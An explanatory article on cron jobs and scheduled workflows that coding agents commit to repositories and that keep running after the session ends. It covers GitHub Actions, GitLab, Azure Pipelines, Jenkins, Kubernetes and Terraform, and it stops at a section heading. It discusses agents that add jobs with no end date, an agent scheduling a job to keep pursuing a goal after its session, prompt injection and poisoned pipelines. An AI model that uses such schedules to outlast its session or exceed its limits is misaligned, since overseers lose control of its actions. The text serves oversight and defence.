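# Scheduled workflows and cron jobs that AI agents commit and that keep running after the session ends

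## What is a recurring job that outlives an agent's session?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task from a person and then reads, writes and tests the files of a software project on its own. Most of the files it leaves behind, such as source code, tests and documentation, don't run on their own. A few contain schedules that an outside service reads, and the service keeps running code at the scheduled times after the agent has stopped. This is a recurring job that outlives the agent's session, and the limits a person placed on the session don't apply to it.

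In a harmless case, a developer asks an agent to fix a flaky test, an automated check that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. This is an everyday request. Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the command list for the company's coding agent Claude Code, uses "investigate the flaky test" as a sample instruction. The agent corrects a timing error and adds a short file that runs the test every night, so the developer will notice if the fault returns. The developer reads the change, accepts it and closes the session. The test runs that night and every night from then on. A year later, the developer may have left the team and the feature under test may have no users. The job is then an orphaned schedule, a recurring job that still runs although nobody owns or needs it. Nobody made a mistake that a reviewer would have caught, but no one decided when the job should stop.

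### The session and its budget

A session is one run of an agent, from its start until its process or sandbox closes. A sandbox is a computing environment isolated from the rest of the machine or network. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in a temporary environment, on one branch of one repository, and can open one pull request per task. A session can last at most 59 minutes, and users can shorten that limit but not extend it.

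The session budget is the set of limits on a session's tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter a model's work), money, wall-clock time, processor time or number of actions. In Claude Code, one option stops an unattended run when spending on model calls reaches a chosen sum, and another caps the number of turns the agent takes. Anthropic warns that the program checks the spending cap against its own cost estimate and that actual spending can exceed the cap.

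Budgets of this sort count what happens inside the run, including work the agent delegates. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, makes all the sub-agents in a run share one allowance. With separate allowances, a run could multiply its limit by handing work to more sub-agents. Even a shared allowance doesn't cover the nightly test, which is not a sub-agent, starts hours after the run has ended, and may never call an AI model.

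### Repositories, build services and workflow files

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. A commit is one recorded change. Developers usually commit to a branch, a separate line of work, and then open a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the default branch, which is the repository's main line. Merging the pull request means accepting it. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit on Copilot cloud agent, describes the usual division of labour, in which the agent prepares changes on a branch and a person decides whether they go further. A commit-only agent is one whose only lasting power is to write files to a repository, directly or by pull request.

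That power grows when a build service is involved. A build service monitors a repository and runs jobs on it, usually to build the software, test it and deliver it to users, a practice called continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). A workflow file in the repository specifies what to run and which event, called the trigger, should start it. The trigger can be a new commit, a call from another program or a clock time. A workflow triggered by a clock time is called a scheduled workflow. The machine that executes the jobs is called the runner.

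Agents already edit these files, and maintainers merge most of the edits. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined about 33,600 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 2,383, roughly 7%, changed CI/CD configuration. Maintainers merged 67.77% of those, slightly below the 71.80% merge rate for the rest. GitHub Actions, a build service, accounted for 96.77% of the configuration changes. Ghaleb counted every kind of configuration edit, so the figures do not show how many added a schedule.

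For the flaky test, the whole workflow file could be this:

```yaml
name: Nightly upload test
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "17 3 * * *"
jobs:
  watch:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - run: python -m unittest tests.test_upload
```

The part under `on` is the trigger. The part under `jobs` requests a runner with the Linux system Ubuntu, copies the repository onto it and runs one test. The line with the five symbols takes its form from cron, the program that has long started periodic commands on Unix computers. The Open Group's *crontab*, part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines the five time fields, and GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* adopts the same order:

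| Field | Unit | Allowed values | In the example | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minute | 0–59 | `17` | at minute 17 |
| 2 | Hour | 0–23 | `3` | of the hour from 3 a.m. |
| 3 | Day of the month | 1–31 | `*` | on any date |
| 4 | Month | 1–12 | `*` | in any month |
| 5 | Day of the week | 0–6, with 0 for Sunday | `*` | on any weekday |

The job therefore starts at 3:17 every night, in Coordinated Universal Time unless the file names another time zone. With `1-5` in the last field, it would run only from Monday to Friday. If a schedule restricts both the day of the month and the day of the week, the Linux version of cron runs the job when either one matches, according to the manual page *crontab(5)*. The schedule `0 3 1 * 1` therefore means the first of every month and also every Monday, not only when the first is a Monday.

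None of the five fields in a cron line holds a year, so the line cannot express an end date. Even `0 0 1 1 *`, midnight on 1 January, runs every year. Something else has to end the job, such as a person deleting the file, a check inside the job, or a platform rule. GitHub, for example, disables schedules in public repositories after 60 days without activity.

### Why a build service is a confused deputy

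In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with more authority than its caller, which the caller induces to act on its behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the term to an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records, which the user could not have done directly.

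Hardy traces the fault to a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and cannot keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct and became dangerous only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

A build service plays the role of the compiler. The agent may only write text, but the service that reads the text may run code, hold secrets such as passwords and access keys, and spend money on machines. *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)*, the security company Palo Alto Networks' analysis of attacks on build services, explains that when the build configuration is stored in the same place as the code, whoever writes the code also controls the build. An agent with permission to edit a test file can often use the same permission to edit a workflow file.

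The comparison is imperfect because the user at Tymshare had no right to touch the billing file, whereas the developer in the flaky-test case had every right to merge the workflow. If the developer understood the merge as permission for a nightly run with no end date, the service is acting on the developer's authority and is not a confused deputy. A developer who skimmed the pull request as a test fix did not knowingly give that permission, but the service runs the job anyway. If the agent can commit straight to the default branch, nobody has to approve the workflow before it runs.

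Hardy proposed capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. With one, the compiler would have used the user's own permission to write the user's output. A plain workflow file contains a time and a command but no such token, and the resulting run gets its permissions from the platform, not from the session in which the agent wrote the file. GitHub separates the two authorities in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. The agent has read-only access by default, and a separate job applies only changes that the workflow's author declared in advance.

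### Four ways such a job arises

Often a person asked for the recurring job. A schedule that someone wanted and looks after is ordinary automation, even if an agent wrote it. Teams ran nightly tests long before coding agents existed, and vendors now routinely offer scheduled agents. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes automations that start the agent every hour, day or week, and its *About Copilot automations* gives the nightly repair of failing tests as a typical use. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories and found 6,345 whose workflow files had at some point invoked or configured a coding agent, with schedules among the triggers.

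The agent may instead have added the job carelessly, as a convenience with no end date. In the flaky-test case, for example, the developer asked only for a repair, but the agent also added a schedule. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment in which people gave agents instructions over the chat service Discord, routine requests similarly led agents to set up endless background loops and a cron job with no stopping condition. Those jobs did not come from committed files, so they are evidence that agents create jobs with no end date, but not that they do so by committing files.

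An attacker can also cause a recurring job, either by planting text or by using stolen credentials. In the first case, the attacker writes an instruction somewhere the agent will read it, such as a public bug report, and the agent follows it as if its user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. To guard against it, GitHub's automations by default ignore events from people without write access to the repository. An attacker with stolen credentials can commit a workflow file without any agent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* describes a direct form of attack, in which the attacker changes the build configuration, and an indirect form, in which the attacker changes another file that the configuration refers to. Through the indirect form, a nightly job set up for a legitimate purpose can run an attacker's code even though its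 workflow file hasn't changed.

Lastly, the agent may have scheduled the job to keep pursuing a goal after its session ended. From the outside, this resembles carelessness, because both leave behind a job that nobody requested and that has no end date. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the session's record of the agent's instructions, stated reasoning and other actions.

The workflow file can look the same in all four cases. The ten lines above could have come from a developer who wanted a nightly test, an agent that added one out of habit, an intruder who had altered the test file, or an agent that meant to use the test file later. It is also hard to tell from the file whether a workflow starts an AI agent. Ogenrwot and colleagues built a detection tool because such workflows often resemble ordinary ones and have no distinctive file names. When they read 200 workflows that the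 tool had not flagged but that contained words such as "agent", they found that 11 did invoke a coding agent. Motive is even harder to determine from the file. The evidence for it is in the request, the pull request discussion and the session log.

### Committed files and processes in the sandbox

This section covers jobs created through committed files. An agent can also start a process inside its sandbox, such as a loop that checks a web page every minute, but that process can run only until the sandbox closes. In GitHub's cloud sandboxes for Copilot, stopping a session saves a snapshot from which the user can later restore files and unfinished work, while deleting the session removes both the running environment and the snapshot. A workflow file on the default branch survives either action because it is stored in the repository, where the build service reads it.

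Two cases with similar effects fall outside this boundary. An agent that works on someone's computer without a sandbox can add a line to that computer's cron table, and the line stays until somebody removes it. Copilot's automations also run on a schedule after the user has gone, but GitHub stores them apart from the repository's contents, so no commit creates them and reviewers don't see them in a pull request.

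Claude Code has a scheduler whose recurring jobs do not outlive the session. Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks* describes recurring prompts that fire only while the program is running, stop when the session exits, and expire seven days after they are created, even if the session stays open. Anthropic says the expiry limits how long a forgotten loop can run. A user who resumes the session gets back the tasks that have not expired. For schedules that should run independently of any session, Anthropic directs users to its cloud and desktop schedulers or to GitHub Actions, where the seven-day expiry does not apply.

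## How does a commit become a GitHub Actions job that keeps running?

An agent's commit leads to the first run of the nightly test on GitHub Actions in five steps. The workflow file enters the repository, it reaches the default branch, GitHub starts acting on the cron line, a runner starts the job, and the job receives its credentials. A commit-only agent does the first step and sometimes the second. GitHub does the other three and repeats the last two every night without further contact with the agent.

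### Writing the file

GitHub looks for workflow files only in the `.github/workflows` directory, and their names must end in `.yml` or `.yaml`, according to GitHub's syntax reference. If the agent saved the ten lines of the nightly test in the project's documentation folder, GitHub would not run the test.

Permission to write to a repository doesn't always include the workflow directory. OAuth apps, which act on GitHub on a user's behalf, have permissions called scopes, and they need the `workflow` scope to add or update workflow files. GitHub Apps, which have their own identity, need a separate permission that GitHub (2020) introduced. GitHub (2023) extended the requirement to creating a release from a commit that changes a workflow file and that no branch or tag points to yet. An agent whose credential lacks the permission can fix the upload test but can't add a workflow file that runs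 the test every night.

GitHub's description of the scope warns that a workflow file can expose a job token with different scopes from those of the app that committed it. An app that is allowed to write workflow files can therefore use rights it doesn't hold itself, which is another instance of the confused-deputy problem.

An agent without the scope can still affect scheduled runs. GitHub lets it commit a workflow file if a file with the same path and contents already exists on another branch of the repository, so it can copy the nightly test from one branch to another. It can also change what the nightly job runs by editing the upload test, because the scope doesn't cover the programs that the workflow file calls.

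### Reaching the default branch

An agent such as Copilot cloud agent commits to its own branch, where the cron line has no effect because GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from the default branch. If the developer closes the pull request without merging it, the scheduled job never starts.

A workflow with a push trigger can run as soon as the agent pushes its branch, before anyone has reviewed or merged the change. According to GitHub, each event has an associated commit or branch, and GitHub uses the workflow files in that version of the repository. For a push, this is the commit just pushed, on whichever branch. For a schedule, it is the latest commit on the default branch, so a scheduled workflow can't run until the agent's branch is merged. After that, it keeps running without new commits, subject to GitHub's rule on inactive public repositories. If the file for the upload test had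 a push trigger instead of a schedule, the test would run once after the agent's push and again after each later one, and it would stop when people and agents stopped pushing.

Depending on the repository's settings, the agent may be able to complete this second step alone by pushing to the default branch, or it may only be able to open a pull request that someone else has to merge. In a fork, which is a copy of a repository under another account, GitHub leaves workflows switched off until someone enables them, so a copied schedule doesn't start by itself.

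### From the cron line to a running job

Once the workflow file is on the default branch, GitHub runs the workflow at the times in the cron line. Each run uses the latest commit on that branch, not the commit that introduced the schedule. If a reviewer approves the schedule in autumn and a colleague rewrites the upload test in March, the job then runs code that the reviewer didn't see when approving the schedule. The owner can stop the schedule by deleting the workflow file from the default branch, even if copies remain on other branches.

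The shortest interval GitHub accepts is five minutes. At that interval, a workflow would start 288 times a day, or about 105,000 times a year, compared with 365 times a year for the nightly test. One file can contain several cron lines, so there can be more schedules than files in the directory.

A run may start later than its cron line specifies. GitHub warns of delays when many workflows are running, particularly at the start of every hour. If the load is high enough, it may drop some queued jobs, so one missing run is weak evidence that a schedule has ended. GitHub advises users to avoid the start of the hour, which is one reason to run the nightly test at 3:17 and not at 3:00. In its plans for early 2026, GitHub promised updates to the reliability of schedules, but its documentation still includes the warning about delays and dropped jobs.

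The same list of plans included support for time zones, which GitHub (2026) added in March. Until then, every schedule ran in Coordinated Universal Time. In a local time zone, a job set for an hour that the clocks skip in spring runs at the next valid time, so a 2:30 a.m. job runs at 3:00.

At the scheduled time, GitHub looks for a runner of the type the file specifies. The nightly test uses `ubuntu-latest`, a machine that GitHub hosts. Owners can also connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners. If none is free, the job can wait up to 24 hours before GitHub cancels it.

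### The credentials of each run

Before a job begins, GitHub creates a token for it called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The token belongs to a GitHub App that GitHub installs on a repository when someone enables Actions there. Its permissions cover only the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, and on a GitHub-hosted runner it lasts at most six hours. On a self-hosted runner, where jobs can take longer, GitHub can refresh it for up to 24 hours.

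The token's short lifetime limits what someone could do with it if they stole it, but it doesn't stop the schedule, because the next night's job gets a new token. The job also doesn't use the credential the agent used to commit, so the test still runs at 3:17 even if that credential expires at the end of the session.

A workflow can also use secrets that someone has stored with GitHub. The workflow file refers to a secret by name, and GitHub supplies the value when the job runs, so the file's author can use a secret without seeing its value. The nightly test uses no stored secrets, so the job token is its only credential.

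When a pull request from a fork triggers a run, GitHub withholds stored secrets and limits the job token to read access. These restrictions don't apply to scheduled runs, which use code already on the default branch. Merging a change from a fork can therefore give its code access to credentials it couldn't use before.

The table below shows how much of the process a commit-only agent controls.

| Step | What the agent decides | What it doesn't decide |
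|---|---|---|
| Writing the file | The times, the commands, the kind of runner and the names of any secrets | Whether its credential may change workflow files |
| Reaching the default branch | Everything, if it can push there directly | The merge, if it can only open pull requests |
| Acting on the cron line | Nothing after the commit | The minimum interval, delays and dropped jobs |
| Starting a runner | Nothing after the commit | Which machines are available and how many jobs may run at once |
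| Supplying credentials | Nothing after the commit | The job token's lifetime and the values of stored secrets |

### In whose name the schedule runs

GitHub records an actor for each run, the account in whose name the run takes place. In a 2022 notice, GitHub explained that it derives a run's privileges, including its secrets and permissions, from an actor. Re-runs used to get the privileges of the person who requested them, but since a change announced in that notice, they get those of the original actor. A colleague with wider access who re-runs a failed nightly test therefore doesn't give the job that access.

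Scheduled runs start automatically, but each still has an actor, and some changes to the repository change who that is. Scheduled workflows run from the default branch, so a user who changes which branch is the default becomes their actor. Someone doing routine maintenance can therefore become the actor for jobs they have never read.

The actor can also change when a user with write permission commits a change to the cron line of a deactivated workflow. GitHub then reactivates the workflow and makes that user its actor. Suppose the nightly test has been inactive for months, and a developer asks an agent to spread the project's jobs more evenly over the night. The agent, working through the developer's account, moves the test from 3:17 to 4:17. Once that change is on the default branch, the test starts running again with the developer as its actor, even though the developer may not have known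 it had stopped.

When a push starts a run, GitHub shows the account that pushed the commit, which may belong to neither the author nor the committer. If an agent pushes with a deploy key, an access key that belongs to a repository rather than a person, GitHub shows the administrator who verified the key. That administrator may know nothing about the commit.

When someone leaves a team, the owner usually removes them from the organisation, the shared account that holds the team's repositories on GitHub. This doesn't stop the schedules that have that person as their actor, because GitHub checks the status of the user's account, not their membership of the organisation. Someone who changes employers normally keeps their GitHub account active, so the nightly test continues to run in their name.

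Some companies use Enterprise Managed Users, accounts that the company controls through an identity provider, its central system for staff log-ins. If a managed user only leaves one organisation within the company, they remain a valid actor and the schedules keep running. The schedules stop if the identity provider deprovisions the user, which means withdrawing the account itself. They also stop if the account is suspended or deleted, because GitHub requires the actor's account to be active.

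Under either arrangement, whether the job keeps running doesn't depend on whether anybody still needs it. With ordinary accounts, an unwanted test can run for years after its author leaves the company. With managed accounts, the author's departure can stop the unwanted test, but it can also stop a security scan that the whole team relies on.

### Runs that start other runs

A job can also recur without a schedule. In self-dispatch, a workflow run starts another run, either of the same workflow or of a second one. In an ordinary use, a failure of the nightly test could start a slower diagnostic workflow that collects more detail.

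GitHub blocks most of the ways runs could start each other by accident. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the general rule that an event caused with the job token starts no new run. Suppose the nightly test committed a report to the repository, and the same workflow also had a push trigger. Without the rule, each push would start another run, which would push another report. The rule prevents this loop but still lets the report reach the repository. Similarly, a workflow that responds to check results, the pass or fail marks beside a commit, doesn't start when GitHub Actions itself created them.

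The rule covers only events that a run causes with its token, so it doesn't block scheduled starts. If a run could add a scheduled workflow to the default branch, that workflow would still run on schedule. However, according to a reply in *Workflows vs actions*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, the job token can't update workflow files, because GitHub wants to prevent infinite loops. For anyone who needs a workflow to edit other workflows, the reply recommends a personal access token, which is a credential that a user creates for their own account. The thread is old, and GitHub may have changed the restriction since.

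The `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events are exempt from the general rule and always create a run, even when another run requests them with its job token. The `workflow_dispatch` event starts a particular workflow on request, from GitHub's website or from a program. The `repository_dispatch` event is for activity outside GitHub and can start any workflow set to run on it.

GitHub introduced the exemption in September 2022, reasoning that both events are explicit calls by the customer and unlikely to end up in a loop. Before that, starting one workflow from another in this way required a credential other than the job token. WordPress, the publishing software, had used a personal access token. On the day of GitHub's announcement, desrosj (2022) replaced it with the job token in *Changeset 54108*, noting that a personal token belongs to a single user and expires if its owner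 follows security advice.

GitHub's reasoning is sound for accidents like the nightly report, where the workflow's author meant only to save a file. It is weaker when code deliberately requests another run and has a faulty stopping condition. To confirm that it has fixed the flaky test, an agent might have the workflow restart itself until the test passes 20 times in a row. If the test still fails now and then, that may never happen. Each request would be explicit, but together they would form a loop. The exemption also removed an accidental time limit, because a chain of runs that depended on a personal access token would break when the token expired, whereas GitHub issues a new job token for every job.

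According to RunsOn, a vendor of GitHub Actions runners, a job token needs write access to Actions to send a `workflow_dispatch` event and write access to the repository's contents to send a `repository_dispatch` event. The workflow that receives either event must also be on the default branch, so an owner who finds an unwanted chain can prevent new dispatches by deleting the receiving file from that branch.

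GitHub added an exception for pull requests in June 2026. Previously, when a workflow opened a pull request with its job token, no tests started, and GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) acknowledged that teams could accidentally merge such changes untested. Opening, updating or reopening a pull request with the job token now creates runs, but they don't begin until a user with write access approves them. Adding a label, editing the description or closing the pull request still creates no runs. The approval keeps newly generated code from running automatically in workflows that may have access to sensitive information. A chain of runs also can't continue through these pull requests unless a person gives approval each time.

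All these rules depend on the credential that a run uses. If a workflow uses a personal access token or the token of a separate GitHub App, the events it causes start new runs as usual, and its pull requests need no such approval. GitHub recommends these tokens for triggering one workflow from another, and advises users to avoid recursive runs to limit costs. An owner therefore has to know which other tokens a repository's workflows can use before judging whether the recursion rule protects it.

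### The three-level limit

The `workflow_run` trigger starts one workflow when another begins or finishes, for example to message the team after each nightly test. By default, it responds to failed runs as well as successful ones. The second workflow can have access to secrets and a job token with write permission even when the first had neither. GitHub offers this so that teams can test untrusted code with few permissions and then take a privileged action in a separate workflow, but it warns against running untrusted code in the second workflow.

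Chains of this kind stop after three levels. In GitHub's example, workflows B to F are set to run one after another following workflow A, but only B, C and D run. The limit prevents one event from starting a long series of workflows. It would also stop a loop in which two workflows each start when the other finishes, which is an easy mistake to make when different people write the two files.

The limit restricts how deep one chain can go, not how often a chain can start, so a schedule can repeat a short chain for as long as its workflow file stays in place. If three workflows follow the nightly test in sequence, GitHub starts four runs each night, or 1,460 a year, without exceeding the limit.

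The three-level limit also doesn't cover a workflow that dispatches itself, because GitHub applies that limit to `workflow_run`. GitHub documents dispatch events as always creating runs and gives no maximum depth for them. The five-minute minimum applies only to the schedule trigger. The remaining limits are on speed. GitHub allows a job token 1,000 requests an hour in each repository, or 15,000 for resources that belong to an enterprise cloud account. Each dispatch uses one request, so the cap slows a fast loop but wouldn't stop a workflow that starts itself once an hour.

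### Limits on time and on parallel runs

GitHub stops a job after 360 minutes by default, and the author of a workflow can set a different limit for each job. In *timeout-minutes being ignored?*, another thread on the community forum, a user found that the default also applied on a self-hosted machine. For an upload test that normally takes two minutes, a ten-minute limit would end a stuck run much sooner than the default would.

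Beyond these settings, GitHub imposes platform-wide maximums, which it says may change. The forum thread mentions a 72-hour limit for a complete run, but the limit is now 35 days.

| Limit | Current value | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Job time on a GitHub-hosted runner | 6 hours | One job |
| Job time on a self-hosted runner | 5 days | One job |
| Total run time, including waiting and approval | 35 days | One run |
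| Variants of a job from a single definition | 256 | One run |
| Re-runs | 50 | Repetitions of one run |
| Simultaneous jobs on standard GitHub-hosted runners | 20 to 500, depending on the plan | Jobs at the same moment |
| New runs in the queue | 500 in 10 seconds | The rate of new runs |

A scheduled workflow creates a new run each time, so the limits on a single run reset. The six-hour limit on a job therefore allows the nightly test up to 365 × 6 = 2,190 hours of machine time a year, although a test that works properly would need about 12. The limit on re-runs doesn't affect the schedule, because each night's test is a new run, not a re-run.

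Authors can also prevent runs from overlapping. GitHub's *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs* describes concurrency groups, which are names that workflows or jobs can share. Within a repository, only one member of a group runs at a time. By default one more can wait, and if another arrives, GitHub cancels the waiting one and replaces it with the new one. An author can have a new arrival cancel the run in progress as well. Since May 2026, authors have also been able to let up to 100 runs wait (GitHub, 2026).

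A concurrency group can reduce the machine time a scheduled workflow uses, but it doesn't stop the workflow. Suppose the test takes 20 minutes and starts every five minutes. Twelve runs begin each hour, and four are in progress at any moment. If the author adds a concurrency group with the default settings, one run proceeds, one waits, and GitHub cancels the rest. Three runs now finish each hour, using a quarter of the earlier machine time. One machine is still busy all day, and the workflow completes 72 runs a day indefinitely. A longer queue would make little difference, because twelve runs would arrive each hour and only three would finish. The queue would fill in about 11 hours, and GitHub would then cancel further arrivals.

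Whoever writes the workflow file decides whether to use a concurrency group and what to name it. If an agent wrote the file, the agent made that choice, unless a reviewer changed it. The customer's plan also caps the number of simultaneous jobs, whatever the file contains. Like concurrency groups, these caps limit only what runs at the same time.

GitHub's list of limits includes no maximum number of runs over a workflow's lifetime. The closest thing to one is each plan's monthly allowance of minutes, which ranges from 2,000 on the free plan to 50,000 on the enterprise cloud plan. A two-minute test that runs every night uses about 60 minutes a month, so it could run indefinitely within the free plan's allowance.

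## Which other schedulers can an agent reach by committing a file?

GitHub Actions reads schedules from files in the repository, so a merged commit is enough to create one. Some other build services also read schedules from committed files, while others keep them only in their own databases. To create a schedule that is kept only in a service's database, a person fills in a form or a program calls the service's API. An agent that can only commit files can do neither, but a deployment pipeline that reads those files may call the API for it.

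A service that reads schedules from files still keeps a working copy of them. *chore(actions): support cron schedule task*, by Xiao, added schedules to Gitea, free software for hosting repositories. Gitea loads the schedules from a database table whenever it starts, but the file still determines them because Gitea fills the table from it.

Some services store a job's schedule in a database, but a file in the repository usually determines what the job does. An agent can change that file with a commit, as it can on GitHub.

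### Schedules in the service's database

GitLab hosts repositories and has its own build system, whose runs it calls pipelines. To run the upload test every night, the developer opens a form, enters the cron line and chooses a branch or tag. According to GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines*, the developer needs at least the Developer role and, if the branch is protected, permission to merge into it. Programs can manage the same schedules through GitLab's *Pipeline schedules API*, but an agent with a token for that API can do more than commit files.

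The person who creates a GitLab schedule owns it, and its runs have that person's permissions. The schedule can become inactive if an administrator blocks the owner or someone removes them from the project, so it is likely to stop when its owner leaves and stay stopped until someone decides to revive it. A maintainer can do this by taking ownership, after which the schedule runs with the maintainer's permissions.

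The team may not hear that a schedule has stopped. The GitLab bug report *Blocked users are still getting notifications for scheduled pipeline onwership takeover* includes mail records from October 2025, in which a request to take ownership was sent to the blocked user's own address and bounced.

CircleCI, a build service for repositories hosted elsewhere, has moved from one design to the other. In the older design, which CircleCI's *Workflow orchestration* still documents, the project's configuration file contains the schedule and a required list of branches. CircleCI advises against this design for new schedules and doesn't offer it for projects that connect through its GitHub App or through GitLab. An operator therefore needs to know how a project connects to CircleCI to judge whether a commit can create a schedule there.

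CircleCI's *Schedule triggers* describes the replacement, which CircleCI stores on its own service. Whoever sets up a trigger chooses either themselves or CircleCI's scheduling system as its actor. If the workflow needs a restricted context (a set of stored secrets that only certain people may use) and the actor has no access to it, the workflow fails as unauthorised. If the actor is the scheduling system, the trigger doesn't depend on any individual user, so it wouldn't stop if someone left.

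### Schedules in committed files

Forgejo, which began as a copy of Gitea's code, works much like GitHub. It runs schedules only from the default branch and ignores those in pull requests. Unlike GitHub, it attributes scheduled runs to a built-in system account. It used to attribute them to the user whose action had caused it to re-read the schedules, which led to problems if an administrator later deleted that user. Forgejo's *fix(actions): the trigger user of a schedule is the action user* substituted the system account. Gitea's developers made the same change on the grounds that a scheduled job has no real user behind it, and Forgejo adopted their change in *Use action user as the trigger user of schedules*.

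This removes a source of errors, but the nightly test also keeps running after the developer who merged it has gone. Someone may still hear about it if the test fails, because Forgejo emails notices for scheduled runs to the user or organisation that owns the repository if the workflow has them switched on.

On Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's build service, a schedule can take effect on an unmerged branch. According to Microsoft's *Configure schedules for pipelines*, the service reads each branch's copy of the pipeline's file and schedules runs for that branch if the copy lists it. If an agent working on a branch called `fix-upload` adds a nightly schedule that names the branch, the schedule becomes active when the agent pushes, even if the developer later rejects the pull request. Someone must already have created a pipeline that uses the file.

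A branch can also acquire a schedule by accident. If the file on the main branch schedules all branches under `releases/`, any new branch with that prefix inherits the file and gets its own scheduled runs. A filter that only lists branches to exclude applies the schedule to all the others.

By default, Azure Pipelines skips a scheduled run if the code hasn't changed since the last successful one. On an abandoned branch, the upload test would stop after one success unless the file contained the setting `always: true`. But if the test has failed ever since the last change, the service keeps running it every night. Microsoft also limits each pipeline to about 1,000 scheduled runs a week, or roughly one every ten minutes, which is half the rate that GitHub's five-minute minimum interval allows.

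These schedules also work for repositories hosted outside Azure, including on GitHub and Bitbucket Cloud. So a commit on GitHub can create a recurring job that an operator won't find among the repository's GitHub Actions workflows.

Jenkins is a build server that organisations install on their own machines. It reads its instructions from a file called a Jenkinsfile. According to Jenkins' *Pipeline Syntax*, a `triggers` block in that file can contain a cron line. Jenkins registers the schedule when it runs the file, so a new or changed schedule takes effect only after one run. By default, builds run as an internal system user, so no person's account has to stay active.

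Many teams use multibranch pipelines, in which Jenkins creates a separate job for each branch that has a Jenkinsfile. Each job can have its own timer. ShellHacks' *Jenkins*, a short blog guide, includes a condition that sets the timer only on the `master` branch. This prevents accidental schedules on other branches, but an agent that can edit the Jenkinsfile can also remove the condition.

| Platform | Where the schedule is | Owner or actor | Branch that counts | If that person's account is disabled |
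|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Service database | The person who created it or took it over | The branch or tag chosen in the form | The schedule can become inactive until a maintainer takes it over |
| CircleCI, schedule triggers | Service database | A user or the scheduling system | The branch chosen in the form | Not specified, but runs fail if the actor lacks access to a restricted context |
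| CircleCI, older scheduled workflows | Configuration file | No choice of actor | The branches listed in the file | Not specified |
| Microsoft, Azure Pipelines | Pipeline file | None named | Any branch whose own copy of the file lists it | Not specified |
| Jenkins | Jenkinsfile | Internal system user by default | Every branch with a Jenkinsfile, in a multibranch pipeline | The schedule continues by default |
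| Forgejo and Gitea | Workflow file | Built-in system account | The default branch | The schedule continues |

### Schedules that a deployment pipeline creates

Many teams describe their servers, databases and permissions in committed files and let software create whatever the files describe. This is called infrastructure as code, and it lets an agent that can only commit files set up schedules that are stored in a service. The agent commits a description of the schedule, and a deployment pipeline with broader rights calls the service's API to create it.

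Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a group of machines called a cluster, has an object for recurring work called a CronJob. This one would run the upload test at 3:17 every night:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: CronJob
metadata:
  name: nightly-upload-test
spec:
  schedule: "17 3 * * *"
  jobTemplate:
    spec:
      template:
        spec:
          restartPolicy: Never
          containers:
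            - name: test
              image: registry.example.com/upload-test:1.4
              command: ["python", "-m", "unittest", "tests.test_upload"]
```

The file does nothing until someone or something submits it to the cluster. In a GitOps set-up, a program called a controller does this by continually making the cluster match a repository. Argo CD, a widely used controller, watches the repository, branch and directory that its operator specifies. Once the agent's file reaches that branch, Argo CD detects the new commit, usually within a few minutes, compares the files with the objects in the cluster, and finds that the CronJob is missing. If the operator has switched on automated synchronisation, Argo CD creates the CronJob at once. Otherwise it reports the difference and doesn't create the CronJob until a person starts the synchronisation.

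From then on, Kubernetes starts the test each night without the agent or Argo CD. The agent never held a credential for the cluster, but Argo CD did. In a standard installation, that credential can create almost any kind of object, so Argo CD is another possible confused deputy. Unlike GitHub, Kubernetes sets no time limit on such a job unless the file specifies one.

Terraform, a tool that manages cloud services through their APIs, works in separate runs. It can even create the kind of GitLab schedule that otherwise requires a form, using a resource type that appears in GitLab's *Feature Request*, a user's proposal for the software that connects Terraform to GitLab:

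```hcl
resource "gitlab_pipeline_schedule" "nightly_upload_test" {
  project     = "12345"
  description = "Nightly upload test"
  ref         = "refs/heads/main"
  cron        = "17 3 * * *"
}
```

After the merge, a deployment pipeline runs `terraform plan`. Terraform reads its state, which is a record of the objects it manages, and checks those objects against the live service. It then lists the changes needed to match the files, in this case one new schedule. Next, the pipeline runs `terraform apply`, which creates the schedule through GitLab's API using the pipeline's access token and records it in the state. Some teams require a person to approve the plan first, while others apply it automatically after every merge.

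GitLab makes the creator of a schedule its owner, so the schedule belongs to the account behind the pipeline's token. GitLab deactivates schedules when their owners leave, but this gives less protection here because the owner is often a service account, which remains when people leave. The user who wrote the proposal also asked for a way to take ownership through Terraform so that deactivated users wouldn't own important schedules, which would make schedules even less likely to stop when someone leaves.

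Terraform can create entries in cloud schedulers in the same way. Sometimes the schedule is harder to notice because it is one field in a larger definition. AWS's *ScheduleConfiguration* describes a managed data workflow service that automatically sets up the necessary triggers when a workflow definition includes a schedule. If a pipeline publishes such definitions from a repository, a reviewer who looks only for new scheduler resources will miss the recurring job.

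### Why deleting the file may not delete the job

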